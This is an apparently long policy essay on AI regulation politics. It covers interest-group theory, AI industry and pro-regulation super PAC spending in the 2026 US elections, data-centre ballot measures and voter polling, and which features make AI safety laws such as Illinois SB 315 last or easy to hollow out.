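Frequent updates to AI law also carry risks, because each revision gives lobbyists another chance to narrow a definition, and companies have more staff to follow technical revisions than the public does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law must not chase technology, however fast it moves, partly because of regulatory capture. A legislature that reopens its AI law every year to keep up with progress could lose more in those negotiations than it gains from better thresholds.

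## How the public side organised: the 2026 elections

Households like those in the worked example rarely organise themselves, but somebody else can do it for them. Olson said less about who would start such a group and who would pay for it until it could support itself. The political scientists Robert Salisbury and Jack Walker studied those questions.

### Entrepreneurs and patrons

Salisbury argued in *An Exchange Theory of Interest Groups* (1969) that a group begins with an entrepreneur who puts time and money into setting it up. The entrepreneur offers people something in return for joining, such as cheap insurance, good company or the satisfaction of standing up for a belief. The group lasts as long as members think their dues are worth paying and the entrepreneur gets enough out of it to carry on.

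Walker surveyed several hundred national associations for *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983) and found that dues were only part of the explanation. Most citizen groups, which people can join regardless of occupation, had started with money from patrons such as foundations, wealthy individuals or government agencies. A group with a patron does not need to collect eight cents from each of 130 million households. Better Markets, which Michael Masters helped to fund, began this way.

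Patrons also decide which causes get an organisation. A group that depends on one donor has reason to avoid positions the donor dislikes, and it may collapse if the donor loses interest. Both problems matter for AI because much of the money backing stricter AI rules in the 3 November 2026 elections came from an AI company and people who work in the industry.

### From Fairshake to Leading the Future

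The AI industry's main election group, Leading the Future, followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, describes how Fairshake built up a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who wanted rules the cryptocurrency industry opposed, and gave money to actual or potential allies in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the Ohio senator who had co-written the Railway Safety Act. Brown lost, although Trump also carried Ohio easily that year.

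A campaign like this can influence legislators it never targets. Those who have seen a colleague lose may avoid the subject, so the fund can work as a threat even while most of it is unspent.

Leading the Future started in August 2025. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. It wants light federal rules that override state laws.

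The network said it had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign, but no published count of its spending comes close to the difference of roughly $120 million. Some of the $140 million was probably pledged but never paid. Brockman, for example, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

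Some of its spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's finding that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### Public First and Anthropic's money

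Public First began a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. Its leaders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, and it has an arm for each party. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and other Anthropic employees contributed. Anthropic itself gave $40 million to a related non-profit, Public First Action, but stipulated that the money could not pay for election campaigns.

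That condition limits Anthropic's direct role in the elections, but not necessarily its influence. If the company pays for a non-profit's research and public education, other donors can put their money into campaigns instead.

The main objection to this arrangement is that an AI company's interests differ from the public's. Anthropic supported SB 53, which largely required what the company already did, but had asked California to weaken SB 1047's provisions for enforcement before harm occurs. Voters might want rules that would cost Anthropic far more, or want companies to build AI more slowly. A group that depends on Anthropic and its staff has little reason to campaign for either. Bloomberg, in a report published by NDTV Profit, describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI".

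However, Walker's evidence suggests that a public cause without a patron often has no organisation at all. Anthropic's interests also overlap with the public's wherever both would gain from binding rules on every developer. Campaigning for a rule that Anthropic opposed would be better evidence of Public First's independence than supporting rules they both want.

Other groups on this side had different funders. Guardrails Alliance, which started in June 2026, received money from AI industry employees and from unions of teachers and university staff. Tomorrow Together, run by two Democratic strategists, spent against six Republicans.

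### Three counts of the spending

Published totals differ widely. Transformer, a publication on AI politics, runs a tracker that collects Federal Election Commission filings every six hours (*About This Tracker*). Bloomberg counted only the two main networks. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) mentions a third tracker, Tech Influence Watch.

| Who counted | Industry side | Stricter-rules side | What the count covers |
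|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | Election spending by AI-focused super PACs, as of 6 November |
| Bloomberg | At least $54 million | More than $63 million | Leading the Future and Public First; the second figure is Public First's own |
| Tech Influence Watch | $79 million for both sides together | Included in the $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |

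State elections explain a small part of the gap. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, and federal filings on congressional races would not show that spending. Bloomberg may also have included staff, issue advertising or other costs. The super PACs' final reports were not due until 3 December, so all three counts are provisional.

The groups that wanted stricter rules spent more than their opponents in both counts that report the two sides separately. Olson's theory would not predict this of a diffuse interest, but a small number of donors supplied much of the money, as both his theory and Walker's findings would suggest. Both sides also spent little compared with other political donors. Fairshake spent $166 million on the 2026 elections and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, by Bloomberg's count.

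### The Bores primary

The largest fight between the networks was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was one of several candidates for the open seat. In an early advertisement, his opponents argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to the public radio station WYSU (2026).

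Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million. Fortune (2026) gives $27 million, which is close to a Politico figure that includes other groups on Bores's side.

Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, another Democrat. A Public First poll in March had put Bores one point ahead of Lasher, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*, but a one-point lead in a supporter's poll is weak evidence of who was really ahead. Nobody can tell from one race with several strong candidates whether the attacks made Bores lose. The result does show that a large spending advantage was not enough for him to win.

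The industry gained less from Bores's defeat than it might appear, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had helped "elevate the issue of AI". Schattschneider would have recognised the industry's problem, which was that it had paid for a public fight about its own regulation when it was already doing well in private negotiations.

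Leading the Future also lost some support because of the fight. Brockman's employees objected to his donations after the primary, and the investor Ron Conway said through a spokesperson in October that he would not donate again. That month Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why win rates mislead

By Bloomberg's count, Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time. Many of the industry's candidates were running in safe seats, which may explain some of its much higher win rate.

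To estimate what the money achieved, one would have to subtract the wins a group could have expected without it:

Extra wins = actual wins − the sum of each candidate's chance of winning without the group's money

Even if its money changes nothing, a group that backs 40 candidates with a 95% chance of winning and eight with a 40% chance should expect about 41 wins. Under the same assumption, a group that backs 17 candidates with a 60% chance should expect about ten. These chances are invented, but they show that both networks could have had their actual records without affecting any race.

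American Mission spent nearly $1.3 million backing two Texas Republicans, who both won their March primaries outright. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* notes that their races "were never close".

By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive races in the general election, and its candidates lost all three. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where its allies spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". But all three candidates were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, so their defeats are weak evidence that industry money hurt them.

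Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The analysis appeared on 29 October and missed some late spending, so the final share may be higher. Campaign finance experts told The Intercept that the groups had pulled back because they realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's own explanation was that primaries were a better way to make candidates known and to shape their views on AI, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Both explanations may be true, since few people vote in primaries and party loyalty decides most votes in a general election.

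Money spent on a safe seat can still be useful after the election, because the winner will probably stay in Congress for years and can help to block bills. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," Leading the Future's spokesman told Bloomberg after the election. But candidates do not always keep agreeing with the groups that backed them. Byron Donalds, whom the network supported for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

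### Data centres on the ballot

Voters had a more direct say on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. On election day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. By Gage's count, the side that wanted restrictions won all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts two industry wins, and Bloomberg reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions.

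The measures were not a national sample. About half were in Ohio, and campaigners presumably sought votes where they expected to win. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that the measures also ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Still, people in very different places voted the same way, and a national survey suggests that their views were not unusual. In that August survey, 65% of 1,000 American adults opposed data centres in their communities, as did 52% of the Republicans among them, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*.

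The same researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words.

| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage, such as the use of water | 28% |
| Noise and other effects on quality of life | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Most of these concerns are about data centres rather than the models they run. Neighbours can organise easily, and they can often stop a data centre because their town can refuse the building. The town has no power over how OpenAI tests a model. Catastrophic risk is harder to campaign on because it has no known victims, experts disagree about its probability, and the proposed remedies are technical rules that a distant agency would enforce.

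Campaigners turned an abstract fear of extinction into everyday worries about jobs, children's safety and data centres, according to a Politico article summarised by the Israeli outlet Ynet in *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026). No Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in this election cycle. Candidates in both parties talked about job losses, but the evidence on that issue is thinner because no ballot measure tested how much voters cared about it.

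The change of message won votes, but it may not lead to the laws that safety campaigners want. A developer can satisfy many opponents of a data centre by paying for its own electricity or building elsewhere. Google, for example, announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. Neither step makes a model safer. The two concerns overlap, since people who expect AI to do more harm than good are also more likely to oppose a local data centre, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*. Some candidates also spoke directly about catastrophe. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, mentioned the risk of human extinction in his victory speech.

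### How much AI mattered to voters

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Other surveys suggest that hardly anyone voted mainly on AI. Cato cites two of these, a New York Times/Siena poll and a Gallup poll. Blue Rose Research (2026) compared 39 issues in January, and Echelon Insights (2026) ran its survey in June.

| Survey in 2026 | Question | Result for AI or data centres |
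|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | How much of a factor in the vote | Crucial or major for 56% |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in the vote for Congress | Under 1% |
| Gallup, autumn | Importance of 11 issues | 10th |
| Echelon Insights, June | Most important issues | First for 1%, first or second for 4% |
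| Blue Rose Research, January | Importance of 39 issues | 29th, but with the largest rise in a year |

These results are compatible because the questions differ. A voter can call every issue a major factor but can name only one as the most important. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that even in the exit poll, more voters gave high ratings to corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than to AI. When NBC asked for the country's most important problem, AI was not among the six answers listed in Gândul's *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite*, which add up to 100%.

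Surveys that make people choose between issues measure salience better. By that standard, AI was still a minor issue in November 2026, and technical decisions about it could still be made through quiet politics. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so nobody can tell how many of the 56% were thinking of data centres, jobs or dangerous models.

Reason argues that the rankings understate the issue, because many people oppose data centres for fear of higher electricity prices and so would name the cost of living as their main concern. That is plausible, but these voters want lower bills and may have no view on safety testing.

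Legislators respond to what they believe voters care about, and that belief may have changed more than voters' ranking of issues did. In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff thought AI or data centres were among voters' three most important issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). After the election, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now be more afraid of voters on this issue than of pro-AI spending.

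### The swing to the Democrats

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and AI was only one of many possible reasons. In a July survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 42% of registered voters thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump and 22% as a vote for him. With a swing this large, Democrats would probably have won many of the same races even if nobody had mentioned AI.

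In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after adjustment for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. This is a correlation, and political preference could be shaping views on data centres. Trump had praised data centres, so people who already disliked him may have turned against them for that reason. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

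The evidence from campaign advertising is no clearer. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Republican opponents had also turned against data centres, so the candidates had less to disagree about. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try a new message.

The super PACs' results mostly followed party lines. The Democrats Public First backed won in the general election, while most of its Republicans lost. In one Florida district, it backed Republican Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. This result suggests that voters were not mainly choosing between positions on AI regulation.

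All ten candidates whom Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election lost. Gage warns against reading much into this, because most were Republicans. The swing to the Democrats cannot explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, but that is a single race. The ballot measures remain the best evidence that voters acted on this issue, because people could vote on data centres without choosing a party.

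### What the new Congress has promised

Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January 2027. Their most definite promise is to investigate, and Senator Ed Markey said that Congress would "need to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Lau and colleagues list Democratic plans to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, how federal agencies use AI for surveillance, and why the government approved chip sales to China.

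It is less clear who would lead this work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against the idea to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee but lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who had not said by 1 December whether he supported one. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions.

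In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects bills on frontier model safety, incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers, and thinks a broad override of state laws is unlikely. It notes that Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has opposed such an override. Two of the new House members have seen a legislature weaken or replace their work: Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's original AI Act.

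Investigations are the easiest promise to keep because a committee with a Democratic majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes or the president's signature. New laws, such as a revised FRONTIER Act, need both. The companies have begun to prepare for the change. Nvidia sought out Democratic lobbyists before its chief executive's December testimony to Congress, and Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028.

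## What makes a rule last once attention falls

Congress may pass AI safety rules in 2027 while members still remember the 2026 election, but later Congresses will decide whether to keep them. Policy durability is a rule's ability to keep its effect after the coalition that passed it has dispersed. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) studies it by following reforms in taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and other fields after they became law. Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008) describes the subject of Patashnik's book as reforms made for the general public without the support of powerful interest groups. AI safety rules are usually in the same position.

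### How a reform changes its own politics

The political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if it changes the politics around it. It may weaken the institution its opponents relied on to get their way. It may also lead companies or other groups to make investments they would lose if the reform ended. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he said that organised supporters usually matter more in the long run than polls taken when a law passes.

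The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks and lowered tax rates. Patashnik and Zelizer explain in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) that it did not change how Congress passes tax bills, so an industry that had lost a tax break could ask the same committees for a new one. President George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the act passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks. Mehrotra and Bayer, in *The Promise and Limits of Fundamental Tax Reform* (2019), also describe the act as unravelling, though not as completely reversed by later Congresses.

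Airline deregulation lasted. The 1978 law that opened the industry to competition also abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had protected airlines from it. An airline that wanted protection from a cheaper rival no longer had a regulator to ask, and airlines soon rebuilt their route networks around competition. Lawmakers cannot fully apply this approach to a safety rule, because somebody has to enforce it.

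The third case is a market in sulphur dioxide allowances, which Congress created in 1990 to reduce acid rain. Each allowance let a power plant emit one ton, and a plant that cut its emissions could sell its spare allowances. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that power plants' emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, and that nearly every plant complied. Companies had bought pollution controls and held valuable allowances, so many of them had a stake in the scheme.

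The market for sulphur dioxide allowances collapsed anyway. Researchers had found that fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide did far more harm to health than lawmakers had realised, but the 1990 law did not let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lower the cap on emissions. In 2005 the agency tried to do so through a separate rule. Several states and utilities sued, and in July 2008 a federal court struck the rule down, partly because it allowed unlimited trading between states. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day. Later rules limited emissions state by state, and by 2012 an allowance sold for 56 cents.

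However, the end of the market did not erode the protection. Emissions were down to 5.1 million tons by 2010, far below the original cap of 8.95 million. Patashnik's theory explains how a reform withstands lobbyists and legislators, but a court can end a scheme on legal grounds however many companies have invested in it. The EPA took that legal risk because it could not adjust the cap directly.

New programmes are most at risk in their first ten years. Patashnik cites a study in which a programme had a 4% to 5% chance each year of being changed or ended, including a 1% chance of being ended. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths would be changed or ended within ten years. The study covered government programmes rather than safety rules, so the figures are only a rough guide.

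A programme can be harder to sustain in its early years if its benefits start late. The US Social Security programme began collecting taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay pensions until 1942. It was losing popularity to a rival programme that paid immediately, so in 1939 Congress moved the first payments forward to 1940.

*How long do policy changes matter*, a summary of research mainly on US state referendums, argues instead that policies last because people stop thinking about the issue after the vote. It finds no evidence that policies create their own support over time. This suggests that fading attention can protect a rule as well as leave it vulnerable. But AI companies are unlikely to forget a safety rule, because they pay to comply with it every year.

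### Features that resist lobbying

Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, urge analysts to ask in advance whether a policy will build or undermine its own support. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is a useful test because several of its features could help it last. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, after the Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Broad support is an advantage because Congress is more likely to amend laws that passed over strong opposition.

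An enforcer with its own income is harder to weaken through the annual budget. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes large developers share the state emergency management agency's cost of administering the law. Legislators can still cut such income, as Congress did with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2025. The Illinois fee also funds the agency rather than the attorney general, who alone can sue for the act's main penalties.

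If a duty starts automatically at a measured threshold, a lobbyist cannot ask an official to postpone it case by case. SB 315's main duties apply above the same revenue and computing thresholds as California's. A developer that crosses them must hire an auditor from January 2028, or within 90 days of first qualifying if that is later. But the threshold can change over time, and a lobbyist who wants it raised can present the change as a technical correction.

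A private right to sue lets people act when a regulator does not. Illinois's 2008 law on biometric data, such as face scans, includes this right, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case under it. But the right gives businesses a reason to lobby against it, and in 2024 Illinois limited the damages each person could recover under the law. Private suits are also a poor defence against catastrophic risk, because people usually cannot show harm until the catastrophe happens. SB 315 gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

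Paid auditors could become a concentrated interest in favor of the rule. Patashnik and Zelizer note that reforms with diffuse benefits sometimes last because they create income for service providers, who then defend them. An auditing firm would have reason to oppose repeal even after most voters had forgotten the law. However, its interest would be in keeping audits mandatory, and it might be just as willing to sell lenient ones.

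Protected whistleblowers reduce companies' control over the evidence, and their disclosures can revive public attention at a time the companies did not choose. SB 315 bars developers from retaliating against employees who manage the risk of serious incidents when those employees report a danger or a violation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These protections may not help much if the company can guess who reported a problem because few people knew about it.

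Public logs that list each change make it harder for a company to revise its commitments silently. Illinois and California require developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but not to list every commitment that changed. Zhu found that Anthropic's marked-up copy of one revision identified all five material changes, while its written account alone did not fully explain two of them. Someone still has to read the logs, such as the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks edits to AI companies' policies. A log also does not stop a company from openly weakening a promise.

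Firms that have already paid to comply gain less from repeal and may want their rivals to bear the same cost. *Executive Action that Lasts* makes the related argument that presidential actions are harder to reverse when they move or alter government assets, such as land acquired for a border wall. Much of the cost of AI safety is staff time and testing, which a company can stop paying for. Contracts could make safety commitments last longer. Tam advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting duties. If a customer's contract required an annual audit report, the developer would still owe one after the state repealed its law.

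### Locked-in mistakes and friendly auditors

The same features can preserve a bad rule. Suppose the first audits focus on testing models before public release, but the models developers use internally later turn out to be more dangerous. Auditors who have built their business on the old tests might resist replacing them. Strong rules can also provoke stronger opposition. *Countermobilization* (SoRelle, 2025), a review of Patashnik's later book on backlash, mentions the decade-long campaign against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010.

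Auditors can also become too close to their clients. SB 315 forbids an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may fear losing next year's contract after a critical report.

Evidence from India suggests that it matters how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. In an experiment in Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit than auditors under the usual system, in which factories chose and paid them. The factories also reduced their pollution. Illinois could assign auditors in a similar way,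 although few firms may have the expertise to audit a frontier developer.

Legislators have several ways to keep a durable rule from becoming outdated.

| Method | If legislators do nothing | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule expires | It forces legislators to reconsider mistakes | Opponents only have to block renewal |
| Scheduled review | The rule continues unchanged | It produces evidence without risking expiry | Legislators can ignore the findings |
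| Threshold updates by an agency | The agency can still change the threshold | The rule can keep up with technology | Companies can lobby the agency |

Romano argues that sunset clauses could make lobbying less intense, because companies would know they had a second chance to make their case with better evidence. She would pair the clauses with a fixed timetable, expert advice and a streamlined vote. Patashnik recommends short time limits mainly for programmes whose beneficiaries are organised enough to demand renewal. He would make programmes with scattered beneficiaries as permanent as possible, or at least have them last ten years.

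Patashnik's advice fits frontier safety better. If a law expires every three years and has an 80% chance of renewal each time, it has only about a 51% chance of surviving three renewals. Romano's streamlined procedure would guarantee a vote but not a majority for renewal. A sunset clause would be more useful on federal preemption. If the override of state laws expired while the federal safety duties continued, the companies would have to persuade Congress to renew it.

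SB 315 relies on scheduled review. From January 2029, the emergency management agency must publish an annual report, which can recommend changes to the law. If training kept becoming twice as efficient every eight months, a model that took the threshold amount of computation to train in January 2027 would take only an eighth as much by the time of the first report. The agency could respond faster if the legislature let it lower the threshold within fixed limits. The limits would reduce what companies could gain by lobbying the agency, and granting the power explicitly would avoid the EPA's legal problem.

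### Six commitments compared

The table scores six commitments on these features as of December 2026, with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as the example of a company framework. The scores reflect the author's reading of the texts of Anthropic's policy and the California and Illinois laws, and of published descriptions of the other three commitments. "Partly" means the feature is voluntary, incomplete or of unclear extent.

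| Feature | Anthropic's framework | White House accord | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer with its own funding | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Automatic duties at a measured threshold | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private right to sue | No | No | No | No | No | No |
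| Paid outside auditors | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | Partly |
| Protected whistleblowers | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes, from 2027 | Yes |
| Itemised public change log | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Firms have already paid to comply | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |

SB 315 has the most features in full, but the audits that set it apart from the other state laws have not started. The accord has almost none of the features. Anthropic's framework scores better, but the company can remove any of its features. The scores do not measure how strict each commitment is, so a durable law may still provide little protection.

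### How to empty SB 315 before 2028

A lobbyist who wanted SB 315 to have no practical effect on a large developer when the audits are due to begin would find repeal difficult, because many legislators would have to reverse a recent vote. Several smaller changes could achieve much of the same result.

| Change | Who decides | What the developer would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the framework and audit duties | Legislature and governor | Report incidents, protect whistleblowers and file an annual disclosure statement |
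| Raise the threshold from 10^26 to 10^28 operations | Legislature and governor | Very little for models below the new threshold |
| Accept a weak federal standard as equivalent | Emergency management agency | Follow the federal standard |
| Stop suing over violations | Attorney general | Comply on paper, with little risk of a penalty |
| Override the state law | Congress or a federal court | Follow whatever federal law requires |
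| Write a vaguer safety framework | The developer | Pass an audit of promises that require little |

Postponement would probably be the easiest change for a lobbyist to win from the legislature. It would require new dates in two clauses, and the lobbyist could argue that there were not yet enough qualified auditors. No auditing firm would yet depend on income from the Illinois audits, and no developer would have paid for one. Colorado's AI Act was in a similar position when legislators postponed it and then replaced it.

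The audits are also the obvious target because other states do not require them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national standard, so a developer would gain little from getting Illinois to drop duties it must also meet elsewhere. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies independent verification as the significant new requirement. Without it, a developer's duties in Illinois would be much like those in the other two states.

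The federal option is harder to exploit. Illinois's SB 315 lets developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the act's own requirements, but only if the state agency finds that the federal incident reporting and independent audits are at least substantially equivalent. A lobbyist would need a suitable federal text and an agency willing to read "substantially equivalent" generously. Even then, a developer that broke the federal standard would also violate the Illinois act.

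The lobbyist would have little reason to fight the penalties. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes at its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity might worry a developer more, but that depends on public attention.

The easiest way for a developer to weaken its commitments requires no lobbying. SB 315 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but lets the developer set its own danger thresholds and safeguards. Before the first audit, a developer could replace a promise to delay an unsafe model with a statement that it "may consider" a delay. The auditor could then truthfully report that the developer had complied with its framework. Neither Illinois's law nor California's prohibits such a revision. Illinois could prevent this by setting minimum standards for frameworks,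 but that would require another bill.
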